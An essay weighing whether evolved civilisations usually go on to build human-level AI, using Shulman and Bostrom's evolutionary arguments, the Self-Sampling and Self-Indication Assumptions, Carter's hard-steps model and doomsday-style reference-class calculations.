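# Do Evolved Intelligent Beings Usually Go On to Build Human-Level AI? Weighing the Easy-Engineering and Difficult-Engineering Hypotheses

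## The two hypotheses, and two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Human-level AI means artificial systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Suppose that evolution has produced beings as intelligent as humans on many planets, and that many of them have reached our stage, with science and computers but not yet human-level AI. The *easy-engineering hypothesis* is that most of these civilisations go on to build it. The *difficult-engineering hypothesis* is that about as many civilisations reach our stage, but few ever build it.

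Both hypotheses are about how often evolved intelligent beings go on to build human-level AI. A civilisation counts as a failure if it wipes itself out first, permanently bans the research, or never finds a workable design. The hypotheses are named for technical difficulty because most writers on the subject have had that cause in mind, but a count of successes and failures does not show what caused the failures.

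This question matters to forecasters because humans will probably build human-level AI if almost every civilisation that reaches our stage does. If almost none does, some remaining step is much harder or more dangerous than it now looks. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, a talk from his time at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Shulman sorted the evidence about AI timelines into two kinds. The first is how good people are at solving AI problems, which shows in the progress of algorithms, neuroscience and hardware. The second is how many problems remain and how hard they are. Fast progress is good evidence of the first kind but weaker evidence of the second, since a researcher can know how far the field has come without knowing how much work remains. The evolution of the human brain is the only completed example of the whole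 process.

### The argument from evolution

The roboticist Hans Moravec used that example in 1976. He compared AI to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people mastered it. Brains likewise show that intelligence is possible. Chalmers stated the argument more strictly in *The Singularity* in 2010. He argued that evolution produced human intelligence, mechanically and without miracles, and that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

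Evolution has large populations and many generations, but it explores only by random mutation, and mostly close to what already works. Engineers have less time and fewer resources, but they can use theory, planning and foresight. Shulman therefore treats evolution as an upper bound on difficulty. If blind search managed to produce a feature, and intelligent search is much faster, the feature should be much easier for engineers to produce than it was for evolution.

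Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote Moravec and Chalmers and then look for the unstated steps in their reasoning. The fact that evolution produced intelligence once does not show that it does so easily. Even if it does, the argument needs a further premise to get from what evolution can do to what engineers can do. The difficulty of evolving a thing is therefore separate from the difficulty of engineering it, and many familiar things are hard in one way and easy in the other. Three of the examples below are everyday ones; fission is from Shulman, who also uses fire and supersonic flight.

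| | Easy for engineers | Hard for engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to evolve | Sonar. Bats and dolphins have it, and so do submarines. | Healing. Almost every animal closes its own wounds; no aircraft does. |
| Hard to evolve | Nuclear fission. No animal runs on it; people built a reactor within a few years of discovering it. | Travel between the stars. No organism and no engineer has managed it. |

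For intelligence, the table's row shows how many civilisations there are. If intelligence evolves easily, the universe may be full of them, and if it evolves only by extraordinary luck, there are few. The column shows what those civilisations achieve. The easy-engineering and difficult-engineering hypotheses are in the same row but different columns, which is why the definition of the difficult one includes the clause "about as many civilisations reach our stage".

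The two hypotheses assume the same number of evolved civilisations, which isolates the question about engineering. Some ways of reasoning from one's own existence give enormous weight to the number of thinking beings. If the number of civilisations could vary along with the difficulty of engineering, this reasoning would favour the hypothesis with more inhabited planets, perhaps overwhelmingly. That result would depend on biology and leave open what the inhabitants can build.

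Treating the row and the column separately is less realistic, because they are probably correlated. If simple, easily discoverable designs for intelligence exist, both evolution and engineers should find them sooner. The comparison handles this by including whatever we can learn from evolution about engineering in the starting odds, before counting observers.

### Evidence that depends on someone being there to see it

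Evolution produced intelligent beings on Earth, but this is hard to use as evidence because nobody could have observed a different outcome. In the handout *Observer selection effects*, Sandberg uses that name for cases where a feature of whatever we are studying tends to go together with there being anyone around to study it. The handout also describes a related wartime problem. Analysts had counted the bullet holes in aircraft that came back from missions, and the statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where there were no holes, because planes hit in those places had not come back.

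The distortion can be large when the observer's own existence is at stake. Sandberg gives a toy model of disasters that sterilise planets. If a disaster strikes 50 of 100 planets and ends all prospect of intelligent life on 45 of those 50, observers later appear on the 50 planets that escaped and the 5 that survived. When they pool their fossil records, they find traces of the disaster on 5 of 55 planets and conclude that it strikes about 9% of planets, when the true figure is 50%. If the disaster were deadlier, they would find even fewer traces and underestimate the danger even more.

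The evolution of intelligence is the limiting case, because every civilisation finds that intelligence evolved on its own planet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, states that intelligence might evolve on 1 in 10 Earth-like planets or on 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and observers would see the same evidence either way.

Sonar is a useful contrast, because people could have evolved on a planet without bats or dolphins. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, you are evenly divided between two hypotheses about planets with observers like us. Either 1% of them also have animals with echolocation, or all of them do. Then you learn that Earth has such animals, which had a probability of 0.01 on the first hypothesis and 1 on the second. The *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on the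 other, is therefore 100. Multiplying the prior odds, the odds you held before the evidence came in, by this ratio turns even odds into 100 to 1 in favour of common echolocation.

The same reasoning can be applied to intelligence itself. Intelligence evolved on every planet with observers, whether it is easy or hard to evolve. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds don't change.

But that calculation relies on a disputed assumption, that we should work out how probable the evidence is only among planets that have observers. Someone might object that under the hypothesis that intelligence evolves almost nowhere, an observer like you was very unlikely to exist at all, so your existence should count against that hypothesis. Most of what follows depends on which view is right.

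### God's Coin Toss

The calculation uses the *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA), the rule that you should reason as if you were drawn at random from a set of observers, your *reference class*, counting only those who actually exist. An observer is roughly any being that can reason about its own place in the world.

Almost everyone already reasons this way in simple cases. *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias*, describes a dungeon with a hundred prisoners in a hundred cells, ninety painted blue on the outside and ten painted red. The prisoners know this but cannot see their own doors. Each should be 90% confident of being in a blue cell, and if they all bet on blue, ninety of them win. This reasoning holds even if the prisoners were not assigned to cells at random, as long as they have no information about which cell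 is theirs.

The rival rule is the *Self-Indication Assumption*, or SIA, which says to favour hypotheses in proportion to how many observers they place in your situation. In the dungeon it also gives 90%. The two rules give different answers only when the hypotheses differ in how many observers exist. The standard illustration is a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. In Shulman and Bostrom's version, God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, each alone in a room, with the rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms, knowing all of this. How confident should you be that the coin landed heads, before and after you learn that your room is among the first ten?

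We first apply SSA, with everyone God creates as the reference class. Before you learn anything about your room, you know only that you are a person in a room. That is true of everyone whether the coin landed heads or tails, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of heads stays at 1/2. Then you learn that your room is one of the first ten. This was certain if the coin landed heads, but had a probability of 1/100 if it landed tails, because only 10 of the 1,000 people would be in those rooms. This likelihood ratio of 100 to 1 raises the probability of heads to 100/101, or about 99%.

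Under SIA, you multiply each outcome's ordinary probability by the number of observers whose situation you cannot distinguish from your own, then rescale so that the results add up to 1. This changes the probabilities before you know your room. Heads gets a weight of 1/2 × 10 = 5 and tails gets 1/2 × 1,000 = 500, so heads has a probability of 5/505, or 1/101, and tails has 100/101. When you learn that your room is among the first ten, only ten people could be in your position on either outcome, so both weights become 5 and the probability of heads returns to 1/2.

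So under SSA, heads goes from even odds to nearly certain, while under SIA, tails goes from nearly certain to even odds. Under both rules, learning the room number shifts the odds toward heads by a factor of 100. The rules differ in whether they count one's existence as evidence before the room number is known.

Each rule has a simple analogy in which its reasoning seems natural. For SSA, *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (Bostrom 2001) uses an urn. A coin toss decides whether the urn holds one ball, numbered 1, or a hundred balls, numbered 1 to 100. If you draw ball number 1, you should be 100/101 confident that the urn held only one ball. For SIA, Shulman uses a radio show that flips a coin, then phones one number picked at random from the directory on heads, or a hundred on tails. If your phone rings, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads, because the show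 was a hundred times as likely to reach you on tails.

With the urn, you were certain to draw a ball however the coin landed, and only which ball was uncertain. With the radio show, you might not have got a call at all. Someone who uses SSA treats existing like drawing a ball, and takes it for granted before considering any evidence. Someone who uses SIA treats it like getting the call. This second analogy may be weak, since you weren't waiting for a call before you existed. Sandberg describes the difference as sampling from actual observers versus possible ones. He also warns that both rules have problems in other cases, so the strangeness of one is not enough reason to default to the other.

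### Who belongs in the reference class

Unlike SIA, SSA gives answers that depend on the choice of reference class. The calculation in God's Coin Toss used a reference class of everyone in every room. If the class had included only people who have discovered that they are in the first ten rooms, all of its members would have shared your evidence whether the coin landed heads or tails, and SSA would have left the probability of heads at 1/2.

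Often the choice of class makes no difference. Bostrom's chapter puts polar bears in ten of the dungeon's blue cells. You know you are not a bear, so you could be in any of the other 90 cells, 80 of which are blue. The probability that your cell is blue is therefore 80/90, whether or not bears count as observers. The choice matters when the hypotheses imply different numbers of beings whose membership in the class is in doubt.

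The chapter illustrates this with a smaller coin toss. A man appears in Room 1 however the coin lands, and if it lands heads, something else appears in Room 2. You learn that you are the man in Room 1. If Room 2 would hold another man, SSA gives heads a probability of 1/3, because on heads you had only an even chance of being in Room 1, while on tails you were certain to be there. If Room 2 would hold a rock, heads stays at 1/2, because you could not have been a rock. Your confidence about the coin therefore depends on what would be in Room 2, even though you know you are not in it.

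If the something else is a thinking machine, the chapter leaves open whether it belongs in the reference class. Its list of possible borderline members includes chimpanzees, Neanderthals, people who have never thought about the problem, and "superintelligent computers", though Bostrom adds that perhaps no intellect can be disqualified for being too smart. Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and weights each sample by the cognitive size of the mind it comes from, so that a vast intellect counts for more than a human one. On that basis he argues for lowering the probability that superintelligent AI will ever exist. Even without the weighting, the basic argument is that it would be odd to find oneself human if minds of another kind were going to dominate the count.

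SIA avoids the problem because the size of the reference class cancels out. Suppose a hypothesis puts N observers in your reference class, of whom n are in a situation you cannot tell from your own. SIA first multiplies the hypothesis's probability by N, because it contains more observers. The sampling step then multiplies it by n/N, the share of the class that is in your situation. The combined factor is n, so you can draw the class as widely as you like, provided that it includes everyone who might, for all you know, be you.

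### A universe with a thousand civilisations

The same counting applies to the two hypotheses about AI. Suppose 1,000 civilisations reach our stage, and each has had 10¹¹ people, which is about how many humans have lived so far by Sandberg's figure. On the easy-engineering hypothesis, 900 of them go on to build human-level AI, and on the difficult-engineering hypothesis, 10 do. Each civilisation that succeeds creates 10¹⁴ artificial minds, a thousand for every person it has had.

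| | Easy engineering | Difficult engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisations that reach our stage | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Civilisations that build human-level AI | 900 | 10 |
| Evolved people | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ |
| Artificial minds | 9 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁵ |

The numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured how many civilisations there are or how many minds an AI-building civilisation would create, and the round figures make the arithmetic easy to follow. For simplicity, the people in the table all live before their civilisation either builds AI or fails to, and the example leaves out any biological descendants. It also assumes that the artificial minds know they are artificial and stay at home, so no civilisation's AI interferes with another civilisation's planet.

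The number of evolved people, in the third row, is the same under both hypotheses because the number of civilisations is fixed. The fourth row differs ninetyfold. The two universes have the same number of observers unless AIs count as observers, in which case one has about 9 × 10¹⁶ and the other about 10¹⁵.

The prior odds are even. If humans are a typical civilisation among the thousand, their chance of building human-level AI is the average of 90% and 1%, which is 45.5%. A likelihood ratio of 100, the size of the shift in God's Coin Toss, would raise that to about 89% if it favoured easy engineering and cut it to about 2% if it favoured difficult engineering. The choice of rule can therefore change the forecast by that much. The forecast also depends on the even prior odds, which, like the other numbers, are placeholders until someone works out what the evolution of intelligence on Earth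 implies about engineering it.

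## Setting the starting odds: what the evolution of intelligence says about engineering

The even odds on easy and difficult engineering were a placeholder. To replace them we need a probability for easy engineering that draws on biology and computing but leaves out any count of observers. It is a weighted average:

P(easy engineering) = P(easy to evolve) × P(easy engineering, if easy to evolve) + P(hard to evolve) × P(easy engineering, if hard to evolve)

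Evidence about evolution changes the weights, which affects the average more when the two conditional probabilities are further apart. If engineers would do about as well either way, even conclusive evidence about evolution would hardly change the average.

### The argument from problem difficulty

Shulman and Bostrom turn the optimists' reasoning into an explicit argument, which they call the argument from problem difficulty:

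1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then producing it is not hard for evolutionary processes.
3. If producing it is not hard for evolutionary processes, then building human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If building it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before long.
5. So engineers will build human-level AI before long.

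Nobody in this debate disputes premise 1, and Shulman and Bostrom are willing to grant premise 4. AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) gives an economic reason for granting it: machines that did most human work better or more cheaply would be worth at least as much as the global labour market. It also notes that social or legal consequences could cancel the incentive, which matters here because a civilisation that permanently bans the research counts as a failure.

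Premise 3 moves from biology to engineering, and facts about evolution alone can't support it. Anyone who accepts it already believes that engineers are good at finding the kind of thing blind search can find, and that belief needs separate evidence. But if you expect engineers to solve even the problems evolution can't, the argument is pointless, because you can predict AI without mentioning evolution.

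### What engineers can skip, and what they might miss

The case for expecting engineers to match what evolution did is that they can plan ahead, which a blind search cannot, and that they have a narrower job. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence. A bigger brain uses more energy and slows an animal's growth, and where life is short the animal may die before its learning is of use. Much selection went into the arms race between parasites and immune systems, and more was wasted on weeding out mutations that had already proved lethal many times. Engineers also don't have to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell, because computers run on electricity.

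An engineered machine also has fewer physical limits than a brain. A brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on the energy the animal gets from food. Its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor runs at about two billion cycles a second.

Still, a thing can exist without anyone being able to make it. AI Impacts gives the example of the water that went over Niagara Falls in the last ten minutes. Nobody could reproduce that exact pattern of falling water, even though it happened. AI Impacts doubts that intelligence is like this, which seems reasonable, because a builder of AI needs only some design that works, not one exact arrangement of matter.

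A more troubling possibility is that evolution depended on a lucky step that nobody has noticed. Nervous systems evolved only once on Earth, so neurons may have been arbitrarily hard to evolve. Computer models predict the behaviour of single neurons impressively well, but Shulman and Bostrom allow that the models might still lack something subtle and important. Engineers could also get stuck on designs that work up to a point and then stop improving. Chess programs, for example, beat every human player, but their methods are of little use for other tasks.

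*Computation complexity of AGI design*, a forum post, gives a reason to think evolution could have produced intelligence only by luck. It treats designing an AI as a search for a program that scores high on a mathematical measure of intelligence, and conjectures that the effort grows exponentially with the program's length. If so, neither evolution nor engineers are likely to find a good program. On this view, evolution succeeded somewhere only because an infinite universe allows infinitely many attempts, and observers must find themselves where an attempt succeeded. To explain the quick passage from ape to human, the post splits intelligence into two modules. It proposes that the hard one appeared by luck in a chimp-like ancestor, and that natural selection then rapidly improved the easy one.

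This is the clearest account of why hard evolution would imply hard engineering, but it has weak points. The author concedes in the comments that exponential growth is no obstacle if human-level programs lie near the start of the curve, and calls the argument "handwaving". A commenter objects to the measure of complexity, which adds a program's length to the logarithm of its running time. A search lasting 2¹⁰⁰ years would add only about 160 bits, far less than the several kilobytes needed to write the problem down, so the measure barely reflects the difficulty at issue. The author also expects people to be able to reverse-engineer the brain and copy the hard module. A civilisation that did this in a machine would have built human-level AI, so the conjecture and easy engineering could both be true.

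### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Premise 2 is false if Earth is one of a few fantastically lucky planets. Under SSA our own existence cannot settle that, since the unlucky planets have nobody on them to notice. (SIA users disagree, and take our existence as overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily.)

Whitmire has criticised the same reasoning as applied to the origin of life. According to *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026), he holds that we should ask how probable life on Earth was before it arose, rather than give it a probability of 1 because we already know about it. On this approach, life on Earth is evidence that life originates easily. But an SSA user will reply that we could never have observed an Earth without life, so the disagreement is again about whether our existence is evidence.

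SSA users can learn more from animals that did not have to exist for us to be here. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles. They remember, signal to each other visually and use tools. The ancestors of crows split from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and recognise themselves in mirrors.

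If evolving a tool-user from a worm had required a one-in-a-billion fluke, we should not expect to find several independent cases on one planet. Shulman and Bostrom treat total confidence in hard evolution as the sum of confidence in each particular way it could be hard, so ruling out some of those ways lowers the total. The effect can be modest. If you began with 50% confidence in hard evolution, divided equally among five stretches of history, and the evidence from octopuses led you to rule out one of them, your confidence would fall to 40/90, or about 44%.

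There are several reasons not to drop even that stretch entirely. All these animals share a planet and descend from that first worm, so they all benefited from whatever luck went into the planet's geology and the worm's evolution. Such a shared inheritance can be hard to notice. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many lineages, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the common ancestor already had. Brains may likewise depend on some obscure feature of the worm. It may also be that the octopus's kind of intelligence doesn't lead toward human-level intelligence, just as chess programs didn't lead to human-level AI.

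The evidence from convergent evolution also stops short of human-level intelligence, which is known to have evolved only once. That single case may be weak evidence of difficulty, because the first species to reach this level might prevent others from following. Humans occupy the niche of dominant tool user and have outlived every other hominin, so we would probably be the only species at this level even if the final steps were easy to evolve.

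### Carter's argument and the five locks

The dates in the fossil record provide a separate line of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time humans took to evolve is about as long as the total time Earth can support life. Shulman and Bostrom use figures of roughly 4 billion years for evolution and about 5.5 billion for the habitable period. Carter asked how long intelligence would typically take to evolve on a planet like ours if nothing cut the process short.

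Biology gives no direct estimate of how long intelligence typically takes to evolve, and nothing obvious ties that time to the life of a star. Unrelated timescales are rarely close together. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) illustrates this with radioactive decay: of about 3,000 listed half-lives, only 38 are within a factor of ten of one year. So the typical time for intelligence to evolve is probably either much shorter than the habitable period or much longer. If it were much shorter, most civilisations would find themselves on young planets, and we do not. Carter concluded that it is much longer, and that intelligence never evolves on nearly all planets like ours.

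He supposed that the delay comes from a few *hard steps*, each expected to take longer than the planet stays habitable. The economist Robin Hanson illustrates how such steps behave with locks. People have one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and we hear only from those who succeed. The expected times are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In one successful run, the locks took 0.00491, 0.0865, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. We can pick out the two easy locks, but the other three look alike, even though the hardest is a hundred times harder than the easiest of them. Even a lock expected to take a million years would take about 0.2 or 0.3 hours on average in successful runs.

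This happens because a very hard step is about equally likely to occur in any short interval of the time allowed. On the rare planets where all the steps occur, their timing is therefore close to random. The difficulty of a step determines how few planets succeed but has almost no effect on when the step occurs on those that do. With n hard steps, the habitable period is divided into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, and the last gap is the time left after intelligence appears.

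A long habitable period remaining after intelligence evolves therefore suggests that there were few hard steps. If a planet stays habitable for a time T and all n steps are completed within it, the chance that they are completed by an earlier time t is (t/T)ⁿ. Hanson calculated that with 1.1 billion years remaining and seven hard steps, only 21% of planets that produce intelligence would do so as early as Earth did. The formula gives about 1% for twenty steps and less than one in a billion for a hundred. If the model is right, there could be somewhat more than seven steps, but not hundreds. Carter first proposed one or two steps, when he thought the Earth would stay habitable for 10 billion years, and raised the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

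The limit indirectly supports optimism about engineering. In *[LINK] How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, an online discussion of Shulman and Bostrom's paper, a commenter who appears to be one of its authors explains that a person might reasonably have feared that intelligence required hundreds of successive hard innovations in brain design. The timing nearly rules that out, and fewer innovations leave engineers less to reproduce. The model also spaces hard steps far apart, so at most one is likely in the six million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. If there were seven steps in all, the last being the arrival of humans, the chance that another fell in that period is under 1%.

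The dates of evolutionary milestones on Earth limit the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was, and a single step could be enough to stop engineers. The hard-steps model can also miss obstacles. If the first nervous system to evolve is usually a poor design that takes over every niche, most planets will stall for good, but the timing on the successful ones will look normal. Mass extinctions may also undo a step, in which case the model undercounts the hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom think plausible rates of catastrophe make little difference, because a planet with more time between disasters also has more chances to complete the steps.

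### Whether there were any hard steps

Carter ruled out a short typical waiting time because he could think of no reason why our arrival should have been delayed. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) reply in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that geologists can think of several, the main one being a lack of oxygen. Long-term human life needs more than half of today's oxygen level, which the air did not reliably hold until about 400 million years ago. Nothing like us could have lived here for the first 91% of Earth's history, however easily it might have evolved. Other planets may have acquired such an atmosphere more slowly or more quickly, and nobody knows how typical Earth is.

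They also question whether a step must have been hard because it happened only once. Their working list of hard steps has five candidates: life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Some of these may have happened several times and left one surviving line. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic machinery about 100 million years ago, independently of the ancestor of plants, and only three such species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would not know that this had happened twice. In other cases the first success may have prevented later ones. For example, oxygen-producing bacteria could have outcompeted potential rivals before those rivals got started.

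Mills and colleagues take away Carter's reason for insisting on hard steps. This does not show that evolution is easy, and they do not claim to have refuted hard steps. A late start for large animals also lowers the limit on how many hard steps could have occurred in the period engineers care about most. Suppose the window for human-like life opened 400 million years ago and closes in 1.1 billion years. We arrived 27% of the way through, and by the same formula the chance of completing three hard steps that early is about 2%.

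Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts that the planet imposed long delays but still argues for hard steps. Without delays, his best fit for Earth is four steps. Adding 1.5 billion years in which the next step could not yet occur lowers the best fit to between two and three. He suggests photosynthesis and complex cells as the early steps. He also counts the traits that set humans apart from other animals as an unlikely step, because he sees no reason a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. Telescope observations may help decide between the two views. If there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on old Earth-like planets, whereas Watson expects almost none.

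For engineering, the human step matters far more than the other two, because building a computer doesn't require reinventing photosynthesis. In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) conjecture that evolution faced two great bottlenecks, the genetic code and, at the human step, symbolic language. In each case, the code and its interpreter are useless without each other, so they had to arise together. That could make language extremely hard to evolve, but it would not make it hard to engineer, because any civilisation at our stage already has a language and can give its machines as much of it as they can absorb.

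### The cost of running evolution again

Shulman and Bostrom also consider a more literal argument, the argument from evolutionary algorithms. It keeps the first two premises but replaces the bridging premise with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the relevant part of natural selection on a human timescale. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies a set of designs and keeps the best, could then produce intelligence without anyone understanding how intelligence works.

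Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computing power needed to simulate evolution by counting neurons, because selecting for intelligence requires letting simulated creatures grow up and behave. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10⁵, they have 10²⁴ in total, and multiplying by ten covers all other animals. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second of simulated time, and an electrically realistic one takes 1.2 million. More detail could raise the requirement by up to four powers of ten, and more abstraction could lower it by up to three. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year multiplies the total by a billion. They give the result as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second. The low end looks like a slip, since their inputs multiply to 10³⁴. Either figure was far beyond the fastest supercomputer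 of the time, which reached 10¹⁶ FLOPS.

FLOPS measures speed, but people usually report AI training runs as a total number of operations. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so a year-long simulation of evolution would need 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations. As of 2026, the research institute Epoch AI listed Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known training run. It also describes a data centre with the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision used for AI.

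| | Operations per second | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution rerun in one year (2012 estimate) | 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ | 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| Training Grok 4 | | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 700,000 H100 chips at full speed for a year | 7 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²⁸ |

The low estimate is about 600 billion times the compute used to train Grok 4, and the high estimate is 6 × 10²⁴ times. Developers often keep their figures secret, so a 2026 model may have used more, but a run ten times larger would close only one of the roughly twelve powers of ten between Grok 4 and even the low estimate. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth lasted long enough, which few people would expect, training runs would reach the low estimate in 17 years, or 21 with the corrected figure, and the high one in about 35.

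The hardware premise fails on present evidence. More efficient selection might reduce the computing required, but Shulman and Bostrom can't tell whether it would do so by 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten. If premise 2 is false, the requirement could instead be vastly higher, because a faithful rerun of evolution would have to simulate many planets to get one success.

That failure is little evidence about whether engineers can build human-level AI, because they took another route. Developers train neural networks mainly by gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust every number in the network to reduce its errors, whereas a genetic algorithm would try random changes and keep those that work best. They also train the networks on human writing, so the networks start from what evolved minds have already worked out. The 2012 range is an estimate of the computing power that one very wasteful method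 would need. It would become important only if the more efficient methods stalled, and their progress so far is a different kind of evidence.

### How far the odds should move

The weights in the average should reflect only the part of evolution that engineers have to match, roughly from the first nervous systems to humans. Convergence and timing both suggest that this part was not extremely hard, though neither rules out one very unlikely event. Suppose this evidence raises the probability that it was easy from 50% to 75%.

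The link to engineering is harder to quantify. How hard something is to evolve and how hard it is to engineer are probably related, but only loosely, with healing and nuclear fission among the exceptions. Some civilisations may also destroy themselves or ban the research, and we can learn nothing about how many from the history of brains. If the probability of easy engineering is 60% when intelligence is easy to evolve and 40% when it is hard, the weighted average is 55%. If the link is much tighter, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, the average is 65%.

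Those figures correspond to odds of about 1.2 to 1 and 1.9 to 1 in favour of easy engineering. They raise the chance that a typical civilisation among the thousand builds human-level AI from 45.5% to about 50% or 59%. Even someone certain that intelligence evolves easily, as an SIA user may be, would give easy engineering a probability of only 60% or 80%.

A bigger shift than this is hard to justify, and the conditional probabilities are guesses. The thousand-civilisation example therefore still uses even odds. A reader who prefers 2 to 1 can double the odds on easy engineering in any later result.

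## Comparing the hypotheses as a random member of a reference class

Your evidence is that you are an evolved person in a civilisation that has not built human-level AI. In the thousand-civilisation example, 10¹⁴ people have that evidence under either hypothesis. Under SSA, the probability of the evidence is therefore 10¹⁴ divided by the size of the reference class. The evidence favours the hypothesis with the smaller class, and the likelihood ratio is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller. The result therefore depends on who else is in the class.

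### Three choices of reference class

The narrowest reference class here is people in civilisations at our stage. There are 10¹⁴ of them under either hypothesis, and they all have your evidence, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The odds stay even, and the chance that humans build human-level AI stays at 45.5%.

If the reference class instead includes all minds, including AIs, it has 10¹⁴ evolved people on either hypothesis. The easy-engineering hypothesis adds 9 × 10¹⁶ AIs, so evolved people make up 1 in 901 of the class. The difficult-engineering hypothesis adds only 10¹⁵ AIs, so they make up 1 in 11. Dividing 901 by 11 gives odds of about 82 to 1 for difficult engineering, and the chance that humans build human-level AI falls to about 2%.

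The exact number of AIs matters little once it is large. If each successful civilisation made ten AIs for every person who had ever lived in it, instead of a thousand, the odds would be 9 to 1. With a million AIs per person, they would be just under 90 to 1. The odds can't exceed 90 to 1, because the easy universe has only 90 times as many AI-building civilisations as the difficult one.

A third class excludes AIs but includes evolved people of all periods, even those who live after our stage. The example has had no such later people so far, so it needs another assumption. Suppose that AI replaces its makers, so that a civilisation that builds it never has more than 10¹¹ people, while one that does not goes on to have 10¹³. If engineering is easy, 900 civilisations stop at 10¹¹ and 100 reach 10¹³, so people at our stage are 1 in 10.9 of all evolved people. If it is difficult, 10 stop at 10¹¹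 and 990 reach 10¹³, so people at our stage are 1 in 99. The odds are now about 9 to 1 in favour of easy engineering.

| Reference class | Our share if engineering is easy | Our share if it is difficult | Likelihood ratio | Chance that humans build human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at our stage | All | All | 1 to 1 | 45.5% |
| All minds, including AIs | 1 in 901 | 1 in 11 | 82 to 1 for difficult | 2% |
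| Evolved people of all periods | 1 in 10.9 | 1 in 99 | 9 to 1 for easy | 81% |

SSA therefore supports opposite conclusions about AI depending on the reference class. Someone who includes AIs in the class should expect humans not to build them, while someone who excludes AIs and thinks they would replace us should expect humans to build them.

The last row is the more fragile of the two lopsided results. If civilisations with AI also went on to have 10¹³ people, the two classes would be the same size and the evidence would be neutral. If AI helped its makers spread and reach a population of 10¹⁵, the odds would be 45 to 1 for difficult engineering, even with no AIs in the class. The 82 to 1 result is fragile too, because adding the later people from the third class to the class of all minds cuts it to about 8 to 1.

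### The doomsday argument

Both lopsided results are versions of the doomsday argument, which Carter thought of first but did not publish. The philosopher John Leslie published it in 1989. *The Doomsday Argument*, another chapter of Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias*, illustrates it with two hypotheses about how many humans there will ever be, 200 billion or 200 trillion. Suppose you give the smaller number a probability of 5%, then consider that about 60 billion people were born before you. If you are a random human, the probability of having your exact place in the order of births is 1 in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and 1 in 200 trillion on the second. That likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises the probability of the smaller number from 5% to about 98%. Bostrom thinks the argument ultimately fails, but also that most attempts to refute it are mistaken.

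If the reference class includes all minds, the huge later population is made up of AIs, and doomsday is whatever prevents them from existing. If it includes only evolved people, the later population is our biological descendants, and AI is the doomsday.

In a 2015 essay for the online magazine Edge, the physicist Raphael Bousso argued that we are probably typical of intelligent beings, so humans are very unlikely to last many millions of years, and a much larger civilisation of machines is very unlikely to replace them. In the table's example, civilisations that fail to build AI survive and multiply, but a civilisation that wipes itself out before building AI has also failed. If all 990 failures on the difficult hypothesis ended that way, hardly anyone would live after our stage. SSA would then favour difficult engineering over the easy universe of the last row, by about 11 to 1 if the reference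 class is evolved people and about 83 to 1 if it is all minds. Whether we count AIs would no longer change which hypothesis gains.

The doomsday argument is much stronger for a species that is alone. If humans were the only civilisation, with a 45.5% chance of building AI and a thousand AIs to follow for every person, counting the AIs would cut that chance to less than 0.1%. With many civilisations, it would fall only to 2%. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin explain the difference in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*. Long-lived civilisations have early members too, so living early does not show which kind of civilisation you are in, and is evidence only about how common the long-lived ones are. *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds* (2012) recommends treating this as a choice between rival theories of how common they are, and the two hypotheses about AI are rival theories of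 this kind.

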